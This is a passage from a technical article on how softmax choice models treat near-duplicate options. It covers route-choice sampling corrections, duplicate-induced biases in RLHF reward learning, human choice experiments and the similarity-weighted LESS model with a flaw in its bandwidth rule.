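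*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) develops a related test, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG looks for the maximum-entropy policy that best predicts an agent's behaviour, where a policy gives the probability of each action in every state. If the utility function is known, MEG searches only over $\beta$, and the measure depends on how accurate the best prediction is.

The algorithm constructs these policies by soft value iteration, the log-sum recursion that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes. Every listed action gets its own term in this recursion, even if it duplicates another. Splitting one action into three therefore changes the policies that MEG compares the agent with, so duplicates need to be merged beforehand or given smaller reference weights.

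### Normalisers built from samples

So far the observer could list every trajectory. For a robot arm or a city this is rarely possible, so practitioners often sum over a sample. Suppose a program draws trajectory $\xi$ with probability $q(\xi)$. For a large sample of size $S$, the plain sum is approximately

$$\sum_{\xi\in\text{sample}}e^{\beta R(\xi)}\;\approx\;S\sum_{\xi}q(\xi)\,e^{\beta R(\xi)}$$

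The sampling method acts as a hidden reference measure. If a program generates candidates by slightly perturbing a few known routes, the sample will fill with near-copies of those routes, and the observer will learn too little from demonstrations near them. Small samples also add random variation. In a test with a robot arm, Bobu and colleagues found that two samples of 100 trajectories produced posteriors with different levels of confidence from the same human demonstration.

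Zimmermann and Frejinger show that leaving paths out of the normaliser can reverse the sign of an estimated preference. They simulated travellers on a network with 15 paths, where the true weight on travel time was −2, and then estimated that weight from the simulated trips. The estimate was −2.15 with all 15 paths in the normaliser and −2.06 with the best 12, but +2.00 with the best eight and +3.35 with the best five. The positive estimates wrongly imply that travellers prefer longer trips.

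Those last two fits did not converge because, whenever a traveller took a path that was missing from the list, the procedure added it for that trip only. The slower paths therefore appeared in the data only when someone had chosen them, so travellers seemed to take them whenever they were available.

In *Sampling of Alternatives for Route Choice Modeling*, Frejinger, Bierlaire and Ben-Akiva (2009) correct for the way the list arose. For each trip, the analyst forms a set $C$ from the path the traveller took and some randomly drawn alternatives. Let $q(C\mid j)$ be the probability of ending up with this set if the traveller had taken path $j$, and let $V_j$ be $\beta$ times the return of $j$. The slides *Importance sampling of alternatives for route choice models* set out the resulting formula, which follows from Bayes' rule:

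$$P(i\mid C)=\frac{q(C\mid i)\,P(i)}{\sum_{j\in C}q(C\mid j)\,P(j)}=\frac{e^{V_i+\ln q(C\mid i)}}{\sum_{j\in C}e^{V_j+\ln q(C\mid j)}}$$

Every $P(j)$ contains the same full normaliser, which cancels, so the analyst never has to compute it.

For example, suppose each set contains the chosen path and one other, and the program draws path $b$ four times as often as path $a$. Travellers like both equally. The pair $\{a,b\}$ comes up when a traveller took $a$ and the program drew $b$, or the other way round. The first case is four times as common, so the traveller took $a$ in 80% of the trips with this pair. An uncorrected softmax would therefore estimate $a$'s return as higher by $\log 4$, about 1.4. The correction adds $\log 4$ to $a$'s side of the formula, so the estimated returns come out equal.

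On synthetic data, Frejinger and colleagues found that models with the correction did much better than models without it. The correction recovers the estimate the analyst would have obtained from the full list of paths. It therefore replaces the sampler's reference measure with one that counts every path once, including near-duplicates. Frejinger and colleagues assume that travellers choose from all possible paths. They concede that this is questionable as a description of behaviour, but they assume it to avoid bias in the estimates. They need a separate term in the return of each path to account for overlap.

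The correction also has a limit in prediction. It gives the probability of a path within a set built around the traveller's actual choice, which a forecaster doesn't have. Zimmermann and Frejinger wrote in 2020 that it was still unclear how to predict with path-based models estimated this way, and they called a sampling correction for prediction an open problem. The recursive logit avoids this difficulty, because an analyst can estimate some versions of it from samples and then predict link by link, without a list of paths.

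### When the trajectory is a text

A language model writes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The finished text is a trajectory, and most texts have a huge number of near-duplicates. Developers commonly adjust these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose their favourite of several responses to a prompt, and a *reward model* learns to score responses so that a softmax of the scores matches those choices. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

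Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, study how near-duplicates affect this process. In one example, three messages, "dog", "cat" and "feline", each guess someone's favourite pet. Like the second bus colour in the commuting example, "feline" should take no choices away from "dog", but in a softmax with equal rewards, adding "feline" cuts the share of "dog" from a half to a third.

The perverse incentive appears when a reward model that assumes IIA is trained on choices that violate it. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea, 40% prefer another, and nobody cares about the wording. Every query shows two wordings of the popular idea and one of the unpopular idea. The 60% split evenly between their two wordings, so the choice shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The softmax can match these shares only by scoring the unpopular idea $\log(4/3)$, or about 0.29 points, higher than either wording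 of the popular one. Training on these scores then steers the language model towards the less popular idea.

This is the same bias as in the obstacle example. If queries had one wording of each idea, the popular idea would be ahead by $\log 1.5$, about 0.41 points. The second wording subtracts $\log 2$, about 0.69, from that lead.

Xu and colleagues prove that the failure is general under some simplifying assumptions. There are two kinds of people, each indifferent between wordings of the idea they like, and the reward model learns one score per idea. The language model itself writes the $k$ responses in each query and expresses the popular idea with probability $\zeta$. Among queries that contain both ideas, the popular idea's average share of the responses is

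$$F(\zeta)=\frac{\zeta-\zeta^{k}}{1-\zeta^{k}-(1-\zeta)^{k}}$$

With three or more responses per query, the trained model's probability of expressing the popular idea goes to zero as the data grow if the fraction of people who like that idea is below $F(\zeta)$. With $\zeta=0.8$ and four responses, $F$ is 0.66, so this happens even to an idea that 60% of people like. The failure occurs because the original model already favours the popular idea. If it expressed both ideas equally often, $F$ would be one half and the idea with majority support would win.

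With two responses, $F$ is always one half, since a pair that contains both ideas contains one of each. The problem is therefore much less visible in ordinary RLHF, which mostly uses pairs. In simulations with 60% support and $\zeta=0.8$, training on pairs produced the popular idea, while training on larger sets produced the unpopular one. The same result holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

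Some other methods fail even with pairs. *Inclusive learning* is meant to make a language model express ideas in proportion to their support, and it uses the log-probability of each message as its reward. If one of two ideas has 60% support, the method makes each wording of that idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. If the popular idea has ten wordings and the other has $M$, the popular idea's total probability is $15/(15+M)$. This is the intended 60% when $M$ is 10, but only 13% when $M$ is 100.

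Copies have opposite effects in these two failures. Extra wordings of an idea in a query lower the score a reward model gives it, whereas extra wordings in the language lead inclusive learning to produce the idea too often. Xu and colleagues expect the second effect to favour long answers, because an idea that takes a thousand words to express has far more equivalent versions than one that takes ten.

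They also tested a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The prompt was a question about whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize. They generated concise answers with GPT-3.5 and more informative ones with GPT-4. They also used GPT-4 to simulate annotators, instructing it to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and to try to learn more about the question 70% of the time. The simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, regardless of the number of responses.

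After training on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. After training on sets with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it did worse than chance and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The softmax predicts this reversal because the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the single concise GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. The experiment exposed the error by testing only on pairs after training on sets of four.

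The experiment used one prompt and simulated annotators, although Xu and colleagues report similar results with other prompts. They leave a remedy to future research but suggest converting a choice from a longer list into several pairwise choices, which they warn may have its own flaws.

### Making learned rewards robust to copies

Near-duplicates can also distort rewards inferred from pairwise choices when people disagree, because the reward model has to combine their preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with ample data and a separate, unconstrained score for each response, the model ranks responses by how often they beat a randomly drawn rival. This is the Borda count in another form. Adding near-duplicates changes which rivals are likely to be drawn, so it can change the ranking.

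Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 80% prefer B to C. On average, A wins 65% of its comparisons and B wins 55%, so A gets the highest reward. If we add two paraphrases of C, A's average falls to 62.5%, and B's rises to 67.5% because most of its comparisons are now against versions of C. B now gets a higher reward than A, although nobody's preferences have changed.

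Such imbalances are likely in practice. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to produce many versions of a few basic answers, and that how many versions of each answer end up in the data depends largely on sampling and filtering.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines the property a reward-learning method would need to handle near-duplicates. If someone adds a response close enough to an existing one, the two should receive nearly the same reward, and the rewards of all the existing responses should barely change. The paper proves that the standard method for pairwise data lacks this property and proposes a weighted version that has it.

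The weighted version represents each response as a point in a feature space, usually the embedding that a language model assigns to the text. The weight of a response is the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights on a unit square. Responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response, at (0.9, 1), lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third response and its copy have weights 0.025 and 0.395, which add up to 0.42, not much more than the third response had alone. In the example with A, B and C, such weighting would make the three versions of C count roughly as one rival, and A would stay ahead.

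Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on descriptions of Paris, written by a language model that also simulated annotators with different interests in food, art and romance. After they added near-copies to the data, the topic given the highest reward by the standard method changed from romance to art, while the weighted method's rewards hardly changed. They designed this case to show the problem, and they say it doesn't show how common such copies are in real data. Their proofs also assume many comparisons between every pair of responses, but a newly generated response often appears in only one comparison.

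The weights depend on how the modeller measures distance. Procaccia and colleagues show that their method approximates what the standard method would learn from the whole feature space, with each region weighted by its volume. Volume in an embedding is a reference measure, and a different embedding would give different weights, just as describing a walk by its speed or by its duration changed the predictions for continuous trajectories. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen geometry. The designer therefore has to specify which responses are close instead of finding the duplicates.

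*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) presents a weighting that works with any measure of distance, whereas earlier weightings required a Euclidean space. It does this by linking neighbouring items in a graph, though the modeller still has to supply the measure. This weighting also limits how much influence an attacker can gain from near-duplicates, however many the attacker adds.

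Copies remain in the next stage of training even if the rewards are robust to them. The trained model uses the original model's probabilities as its reference measure, so if all versions of an answer earn the same reward, the answer's total probability includes one term for each version, even after the comparisons are reweighted.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, avoid scores altogether. They propose training a language model towards a *maximal lottery*, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution would beat on average in majority comparisons. In the example above, majorities prefer A to both B and C, so the lottery always picks A, and paraphrases of C make no difference. When majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery spreads its probability over several responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe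 the method as independent of irrelevant alternatives, but they mean a version of Arrow's condition from voting theory, which is different from the property that the softmax obeys.

Exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues note that approximate copies can, however close they are. If 51% of people prefer a paraphrase of A to A, all the probability moves to the paraphrase. This is harmless if the two mean the same thing, but the method still fails the requirement that small changes in the list have small effects on individual responses.

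Another possible remedy is to keep the softmax but build groups of similar responses into the reward model. Pitis suggests assuming IIA only within each group, as transport researchers do with the nested logit model. As far as Pitis knew in 2026, nobody had yet developed a version of RLHF that does this.

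## Do people count similar trajectories separately?

The left/right example suggests a direct test of the softmax on people: add near-duplicates on the right and see whether fewer people go left.

### The online grid study

Bobu and colleagues ran this test with 80 adults in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks. Each participant saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and several trajectories from a start to a goal, and picked one based on keeping the path short and avoiding the obstacle.

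Each participant saw one of two grids. In the control grid, one good trajectory passed the obstacle on the left, and its mirror image, in the same colour, passed it on the right. The test grid had two more trajectories on the right, with the same length, colour and number of turns as the first. Both grids also contained a longer trajectory straight through the obstacle as an attention check. Three people failed it, which left 40 in the control group and 37 in the test group.

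A softmax prediction normally requires knowledge of people's rewards, and participants may care about things that the experimenter never mentioned, such as keeping well clear of the obstacle. The control group makes this knowledge unnecessary. In that group 47.5% chose left, so the odds of left against right were 0.475/0.525, or about 0.90. Under the softmax these odds equal $e^{\beta(R_L-R_R)}$, whatever the participants care about. If the two groups have the same tastes and the added trajectories are as good as the original one, the prediction for the test grid needs nothing else:

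$$P(\text{left})=\frac{0.90}{0.90+3}\approx 0.23$$

The rival model is LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), which divides each trajectory's weight by the density of trajectories with similar features. For this grid, Bobu and colleagues assumed a density of one on the left and three on the right. The three right-hand trajectories then count as one, and the prediction for left stays at 47.5%.

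In the test group, 41% chose left. On a chi-square test, which compares observed counts with predicted ones, the choices differed significantly from the softmax prediction (χ² = 6.27, p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (χ² = 0.72, p = 0.4).

The softmax's error is large in reward units. An observer who fitted a softmax to the test group's choices alone would infer that people prefer left by $\log(3\times0.41/0.59)$, or about 0.73 points at $\beta=1$. The control group's choices imply a difference of about −0.10, a very slight preference for right.

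### How much 77 choices can establish

A small sample can easily miss a real difference, so a non-significant result does not prove that LESS is right. Bobu and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which finds how far the true shares could plausibly be from a prediction. The bound was 0.22 for LESS and 0.39 for the softmax. These are distances between lists of proportions, and with two options they correspond to about 16 and 28 percentage points in the share for left. The data are therefore still compatible with a true share of 32%, which is closer to the softmax's prediction of 23% than to LESS's 47.5%.

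The chi-square tests also treat the control share of 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. Allowing for its sampling error raises the p-value for the softmax from about 0.01 to about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The odds of choosing right over left were 21:19 in the control group and 22:15 in the test group, so the three trajectories on the right attracted people about 1.3 times as strongly as one. The softmax predicts a factor of 3, and LESS predicts a factor of 1. The estimate is much closer to LESS's prediction, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.3 and includes both. With ten times as many participants and the same shares, the interval would shrink to roughly 1.0 to 1.8 and exclude the softmax's prediction.

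Both models predict an even split among the three right-hand trajectories, but participants preferred the one that visited the most squares in the rightmost column. When Bobu and colleagues compared the models on all four good trajectories separately, the softmax still differed significantly from the data and LESS did not (p = 0.12), but the equivalence bounds moved closer together, to 0.36 and 0.29. The researchers suspect that people cared about something the models left out, such as distance from the obstacle. If the favourite was better than the original right-hand trajectory, the softmax should have predicted even less than 23% for the left-hand one, so this preference does not explain why the softmax did badly.

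However, differences between people might explain it. Suppose half of the participants prefer left by 2.5 points, the other half prefer right by 2.5 points, and everyone follows a softmax with $\beta=1$ that counts every copy. On the control grid, 50% of all participants go left. On the test grid, 80% of the first half and 3% of the second go left, so the overall share is 41%, as observed. The share changes little because most people's preferences are so strong that two extra copies rarely change their choice.

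People could have such strong preferences between two mirror-image paths, though it may seem unlikely. In other choice experiments, Liew, Howe and Little (2016), in *The appropriacy of averaging in the study of context effects*, found that many individuals leaned heavily towards one attribute of the options, and that these biases were much larger than any effect of the other options on offer. Each person in the grid study saw only one grid. A study in which each participant chooses many times on both grids could separate strong individual preferences from a tendency to merge copies.

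The result also provides little evidence about the particular formula in LESS, because a modeller who treated the three right-hand trajectories as one option would have made the same prediction. Bobu and colleagues describe the data as simplistic and would like studies in more realistic settings, where people's true rewards are harder to find out.

### Copies of a fire exit

A virtual reality experiment comes closer to real navigation. In *An investigation into the influence of context effects on crowd exit selection*, Teng, Wang and colleagues (2024) put 131 people in a simulated burning building. Exit A was 30 metres away and exit B was 20 metres away. In the least crowded scenario, ten simulated people stood near B and nobody stood near A. Other versions added a third exit, which either matched A or B in distance and crowding or was somewhat worse than one of them.

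| Exits in the room | Chose A | Chose B | Chose the new exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 89 | 42 | – |
| A, B and an equal copy of A | 78 | 28 | 25 |
| A, B and an equal copy of B | 78 | 30 | 23 |
| A, B and a worse version of A | 94 | 30 | 7 |

If people treated A and its equal copy as one option, 42 of them should still have chosen B. The softmax predicts 25, and 28 actually chose B. When the copy resembled B instead, 89 people should have chosen A if they treated B and its copy as one option, while the softmax predicts 67. The actual number was 78, halfway between the two predictions. At first sight, people seem to have counted the copies to a considerable extent, unlike the participants in the grid study.

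The last row makes this reading doubtful. When the worse version of A was available, only seven people chose it, yet B lost 12 people. B lost only two more when the added option was an equal copy of A instead. The same 131 people went through all the scenarios, so practice may have led some of them to stop choosing B, regardless of how many copies A had. People also didn't treat A and its equal copy as fully interchangeable, since three times as many chose A.

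Teng and colleagues nevertheless report a significant "similarity effect", meaning that a copy draws people away from the exit it resembles and so favours the other one. Their published averages match a scoring of 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for the new exit. Everyone who takes the new exit then raises the average, whichever exit they would otherwise have used, so the test can't show which exit lost people to the copy. In their more crowded scenarios, with 25 simulated people at B, too few participants chose B for the counts to help much.

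Two doors at the same distance are also less alike than two walks that differ by a few footsteps. Someone escaping a fire may have good reason to treat a second door as a separate way out.

Experiments on congestion do not show whether people count similar trajectories separately. In *Investigating and modeling day-to-day route choices based on laboratory experiments. Part II* (2023), groups of 16 or 24 people chose repeatedly among two or three routes that became slower as more people used them. In such experiments, people have a practical reason to spread over all the routes, and adding a copy of a route also changes the speed of the others.

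Researchers who study travel outside the laboratory have not settled this question either. Dixit, Cats and colleagues write in *Perception of overlap in multi-modal urban transit route choice* that earlier research on how public transport users perceive overlapping routes is inconclusive.

### Rectangles, candidates and gambles

Psychologists have more evidence on similar options that are not routes. In 1972 Amos Tversky tested whether adding an option hurts a similar existing option more than a dissimilar one. All eight participants showed this similarity effect when choosing between gambles, six of eight showed it when choosing between scholarship candidates, and only three of eight showed it in a perceptual task.

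In *Not Just for Consumers*, Trueblood, Brown and colleagues (2013) later found the effect in perception too. They showed 62 students three rectangles at a time and asked which had the largest area. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different proportions, and the third closely resembled one of them. Over hundreds of trials, students chose the rectangle without a near-copy more often than the one with a near-copy, and 69% of them showed this pattern.

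Results like these contradict IIA, because the odds between the two original rectangles depend on which of them has a near-copy. But they do not show that people merge the copies into one option. As with the car and the two buses, the softmax gives the dissimilar option a third, and merging gives it a half. If people chose the dissimilar option 36% of the time and each of the similar ones 32% of the time, that would count as a similarity effect, but the shares would be much closer to the softmax. For predicting which side someone will take around an obstacle, the size of the effect matters more than whether it exists. The literature is also rife with conflicting definitions, according to the *Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*.

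The effect is also fragile. In *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects*, Trueblood, Liu and colleagues (2023) discuss it alongside two other effects of adding an option, and cite earlier work in which rearranging the options on the screen removed or reversed such effects. They explain this by proposing that people compare two options at a time on one attribute, such as price, and that each comparison raises the preference for one option and lowers it for the other by the same amount. In their simulations, a similarity effect appears if people spend more time comparing similar options. A picture that shows three similar paths side by side may encourage these comparisons, whereas a walker in a town may see only one path at a time.

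### When an extra option attracts people

A near-copy that is slightly worse can have the opposite effect and make the original more popular, which psychologists call the *attraction effect*. Trueblood and colleagues give the example of a traveller choosing between an expensive flight at a good time and a cheaper one at an inconvenient time. If an airline adds a third flight at the same time as the cheaper one but at a higher price, the traveller would never take it, yet it can make the cheaper flight look better.

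The softmax cannot produce an attraction effect, because every added option increases the normaliser and so lowers the probability of all existing options. Dividing by density doesn't help, since a near-copy also lowers the weight of the original. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* explains that the effect violates *regularity*, the rule that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely. Regularity is a weaker requirement than IIA, so a model can drop IIA and still fail to predict the attraction effect.

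It is unclear whether the effect would occur with paths. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) reports robust attraction effects when options differed in visible quantities, such as the volume of a bottle. In samples totalling about 6,000 adults, the effect reversed when options differed in qualities such as colour, so that the worse copy made people less likely to choose the original. Paths can differ in quantities, such as length, and in qualities, such as whether they pass on the left or the right. In the fire experiment, the number of people who chose A rose from 89 to 94 when a worse version of it was present, which is too small a change to settle the question.

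People may also like an option more simply because it leads to a further choice. In *The lure of choice* (Bown, Read and Summers, 2002), participants chose between a single item and a pair of items, and those who took the pair then chose one item from it. Participants were more likely to end up with a given item if it had started out as part of the pair. Bown's 2006 doctoral thesis reports ten experiments on this preference, with 2,426 participants. There is a similar result for paths in rats. According to O'Reilly's *People Think Choice Equals Control*, which retells an experiment from a book by the psychologist Sheena Iyengar, rats consistently preferred a branching path to a direct one, although both led to the same amount of the same food.

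These results favour the softmax over merging in the three-path network. A traveller who likes having a choice would be more likely than not to take the road that two of the paths share. The softmax predicts a probability of two thirds, while merging predicts one half. The grid study may have found a different result because its participants saw every complete path at once and had no later choice to look forward to. But people who like choosing between two different items may not care about choosing which side of a flower bed to walk along.

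## How does weighting trajectories by similarity work?

LESS, the model that came closer than the softmax in the grid study, divides each trajectory's weight by a count of similar trajectories, with partly similar ones counted as fractions. Bobu and colleagues derived the model from an economic theory of choice. Most of its difficulties come from how it measures similarity.

### From attributes to features

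Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, proposed the underlying theory, which they call the *attribute rule*. It treats each option as a bundle of attributes. A person first picks an attribute from those on offer, with probability proportional to its value, and then picks one of the options that have it. If $w(x)$ is the value of attribute $x$ and $s(x,o)$ is the degree to which option $o$ has it (usually 0 or 1), the probability of choosing $o$ is

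$$P(o)=\sum_{x\text{ in }o}\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{x'\text{ on offer}}w(x')}\cdot\frac{s(x,o)}{\sum_{o'}s(x,o')}$$

In one example, the options are a train and three buses that differ only in colour. The attribute "bus" has a value of 3 and "train" has a value of 2. The train has a probability of 0.4 against one bus. It still has 0.4 against all three, and each bus gets 0.2. A softmax that gave the same probabilities for the train and one bus would reduce the train's probability to 2/11, or 18%, when the other two buses were added.

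The attribute rule also handles partial overlap. Suppose a large airline flies to two destinations and two small airlines each fly to a different one of them. A traveller likes both destinations equally and doesn't care which airline she uses. She picks a destination and then splits her choices evenly between the airlines that serve it. The large airline therefore gets three quarters of her choices when it competes with one small airline, and half when it competes with both. A softmax that gave it the same three quarters against one small airline would give it 60% against both.

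In the three-path network, the attributes could be roads. Let the lone road have a value of 1, the shared road $1-\theta$, and each branch after it $\theta$. The lone path is then chosen with probability $1/(2+\theta)$, which is close to a half when the other two paths share nearly everything and close to a third when they share almost nothing. The softmax lacks this sensitivity to overlap. But attribute values are always positive, so every extra road would make a route more attractive, which makes the model unsuitable for describing a walker who wants to get home quickly.

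Bobu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each trajectory a single attribute, namely its complete list of feature values, $\phi(\xi)$. The value of that attribute is the exponentiated return:

$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\phi(\xi))}}{\sum_{\text{distinct }\phi}e^{\beta R(\phi)}}\cdot\frac{1}{n(\xi)}$$

Here $n(\xi)$ is the number of listed trajectories with exactly the same features as $\xi$, so those trajectories share one weight equally. If all trajectories have different features, every $n(\xi)$ is 1 and the formula is the ordinary softmax.

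The result depends heavily on which features the modeller lists. If length is the only feature, the left trajectory and the three right-hand ones have identical features, and each gets a quarter of the probability, as in the softmax. To merge only the right-hand trajectories, the modeller must include a feature that distinguishes the two sides, even if the walker has no preference between them. Bobu and colleagues accept this and point out that LESS uses features to judge similarity whether or not they affect the reward.

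### Partial similarity

Two walks that differ by a few footsteps rarely have exactly equal features, so a rule for exact copies would still treat them as separate options. LESS therefore replaces the count of copies with a sum of similarities, the feature density $D(\xi)$:

$$P(\xi)\;\propto\;\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{D(\xi)},\qquad D(\xi)=\sum_{\xi'}s(\xi,\xi')$$

In a continuous space, an integral replaces the sum. A trajectory's density includes its similarity to itself, which we can set to 1. In the left/right example with three right-hand trajectories and equal returns, suppose the left trajectory resembles none of the others. Its density is 1, and each right-hand trajectory has density $1+2s$, where $s$ is the similarity between any two of them.

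| Similarity among right-hand trajectories | Density of each right-hand trajectory | Probability of left | Probability of each right-hand trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Bobu and colleagues introduce the model on their conference poster with the last case, where going left has probability one half and each path on the right has probability one sixth.

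With $N$ right-hand trajectories, the whole group has $N/(1+(N-1)s)$ times the weight of a single one. In the softmax this multiple is $N$, which grows without limit. In LESS it cannot exceed $1/s$, which is 1.25 at a similarity of 0.8, so the probability of going left is at least 0.44 however many copies the modeller lists. LESS also makes more plausible predictions when an option disappears. If a parked van blocks one of three right-hand trajectories with similarity 0.8, the probability of going left rises only from 0.46 to 0.47, much less than in the softmax.

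### The kernel and its bandwidth

To turn distances between features into similarities, Bobu and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function that is highest at distance zero:

$$s(\xi,\xi')=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(\xi)-\phi(\xi')\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The factor in front is the same for every pair, so it cancels in the choice probabilities. The *bandwidth*, $\sigma$, sets how far apart two trajectories can be and still count as similar. At a distance of one bandwidth, the similarity is 61% of its maximum, and at three bandwidths it is about 1%.

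Suppose the only feature is where a trajectory passes the obstacle. The left trajectory passes one metre to the left of the obstacle's centre, and the other three pass 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres to the right. If all four trajectories have equal returns, LESS makes the following predictions.

| Bandwidth | Probability of left |
|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.25 |
| 10 cm | 0.38 |
| 50 cm | 0.49 |
| 2 m | 0.30 |
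| 20 m | 0.25 |

With a bandwidth of one centimetre, each trajectory resembles only itself, so all the densities are equal. At 20 metres, all four trajectories count as almost identical, so the densities are nearly equal. Equal densities cancel, so LESS reduces to the softmax at both extremes. It corrects for copies only when the bandwidth is wide compared with the gaps within a group and narrow compared with the gaps between groups.

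The result for small bandwidths holds for a finite list of trajectories with distinct features. In a continuous space, every trajectory has neighbours arbitrarily close to it, and a smaller bandwidth makes the correction more exact. As the bandwidth approaches zero, the weight of a range of features depends on its width and the returns in it, but no longer on how many trajectories produce those features. LESS is then a softmax whose reference measure is uniform over features.

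This makes the model independent of the coordinates for trajectories, but not of the coordinates for features. If the modeller uses a walk's duration as the feature instead of its speed, the predictions still change as they did with the softmax.

### A flaw in the rule for choosing the bandwidth

Bobu and colleagues want the data to set the bandwidth. They treat the summed similarities as an estimate of how densely trajectories fill the feature space, and they look for the bandwidth under which the listed trajectories are most likely:

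$$\sigma^*=\arg\max_\sigma\sum_{\xi}\log\sum_{\xi'}s(\xi,\xi')$$

As printed, the inner sum runs over all listed trajectories, including $\xi$ itself. The similarity of a trajectory to itself is $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, which grows without limit as the bandwidth $\sigma$ shrinks, and no other term can be negative. The total therefore also grows without limit, so no bandwidth maximises it. Following the rule would push the bandwidth towards zero, where the correction vanishes for any list of distinct trajectories.

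Statisticians have long known about this problem. *Kernel Estimator and Bandwidth Selection for Density and its Derivatives* (2020) describes the "trivial maximum" at zero and the usual fix, which is to leave each point's own term out of the inner sum. *Bandwidth Selection of Density Estimators over Treespaces* (2025) gives the same leave-one-out formula as one of the most popular methods. The LESS chapter of Bobu's doctoral thesis, *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2023), repeats the original rule with the self-terms included.

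The experiments probably did not follow the printed rule exactly. Their robot-arm motions vary continuously, so exact ties in features are unlikely, and a bandwidth near zero would have made LESS and the softmax agree, which they did not. A program that left out the self-terms, or searched only a fixed range of bandwidths, would have avoided the problem.

Leaving out the self-terms does not guarantee a good bandwidth either. With the four trajectories above, the leave-one-out rule gives a bandwidth of about 1.15 metres, at which left gets only 39%. The left trajectory's nearest neighbour is 1.9 metres away, so without its own term, only a wide bandwidth makes it at all likely. The rule fits the bandwidth to the spread of the trajectories, which may not be the distance at which a walker stops thinking of two paths as one.

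*A flexible method for estimating luminosity functions via Kernel Density Estimation* (2022) reports that, in data on the brightness and distance of astronomical objects, leaving out one observation is not enough when values repeat. Similarly, if every trajectory on a grid has a duplicate with exactly the same features, the duplicate's term grows without limit just as the self-term did, so the program must leave out a trajectory's duplicates along with the trajectory itself.

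The kernel also has a smaller error. Its front factor is correct for a single feature, but with $k$ features it should be raised to the power $k$. The error doesn't affect choices at a given bandwidth, but it biases a leave-one-out comparison of bandwidths towards wide ones.

### Side effects of dividing by density

The density counts every neighbour, including those that almost nobody would choose. Suppose there is one trajectory on each side, both equally good, so each has probability 0.5. Then add a second right-hand trajectory with similarity 0.8 to the first, but five points worse. At $\beta=1$ it adds almost nothing to the right-hand side, but it raises the density of the good right-hand trajectory from 1 to 1.8. The predicted probability of going left therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.64.

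This prediction violates regularity, because adding an option makes an existing one more likely. The attribute rule cannot violate regularity, because Gul and colleagues prove that every attribute rule is equivalent to picking the best option under randomly varying utilities. The violation arises when LESS replaces exact copies with partial similarity. It stays small if the return changes gradually with the features, since similar trajectories then have similar returns. It could be large close to an obstacle, where a shift of a few centimetres causes a collision.

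Adding copies of a trajectory also lowers the probability of trajectories that only partly resemble it. Suppose paths A and B both pass on the right and have a similarity of 0.5, while C passes on the left and resembles neither. If all three are equally good, LESS gives C 43% and A and B 29% each. If the modeller lists A ten times, C gets 47% and the ten copies of A get 45% together, but B falls to 8%. The predicted split between left and right hardly changes, but B's probability depends on how many times the modeller happened to list A.

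Halpern and colleagues propose robustness to near-copies as a first benchmark for methods that learn rewards from comparisons. By the same standard, a choice model should leave B's probability nearly unchanged when near-copies of A are added, but LESS does not. The weights that Procaccia and colleagues developed for such comparisons would meet this standard, because exact copies of A would split A's region of the feature space and leave B's region unchanged. These weights need no bandwidth, although the modeller must set the boundary of the space. In their test on descriptions of Paris, Procaccia and colleagues used a cube around the embeddings, and other choices gave similar results.

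But the same weights would make odd predictions about individual paths. Suppose four trajectories pass the obstacle at −1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres, in a space that runs from −2 to 2 metres. The left trajectory gets a sensible 49%. The middle one on the right gets only 2.5%, because it has a close neighbour on each side, while those neighbours get about 24% and 25%. LESS with a bandwidth of 50 centimetres gives each of the three on the right about 17%. Procaccia and colleagues designed their weights to balance a dataset, where only the total for each group of copies matters much, and they invite others to try different weighting schemes.

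### Inference in simulation

LESS changes the probability of each demonstration, so it also changes what an observer infers from that demonstration. Bobu and colleagues first tested this with simulated people who teach a robot how to cross a grid containing two objects. Each simulated person had one of eight rewards for staying near the objects or away from them. For each reward, the researchers drew 150 sets of demonstrations from the softmax and 150 from LESS, which made 1,200 sets per model. They then ran Bayesian inference with both models on every set and recorded the posterior probability of the true reward and whether that reward was the most probable.

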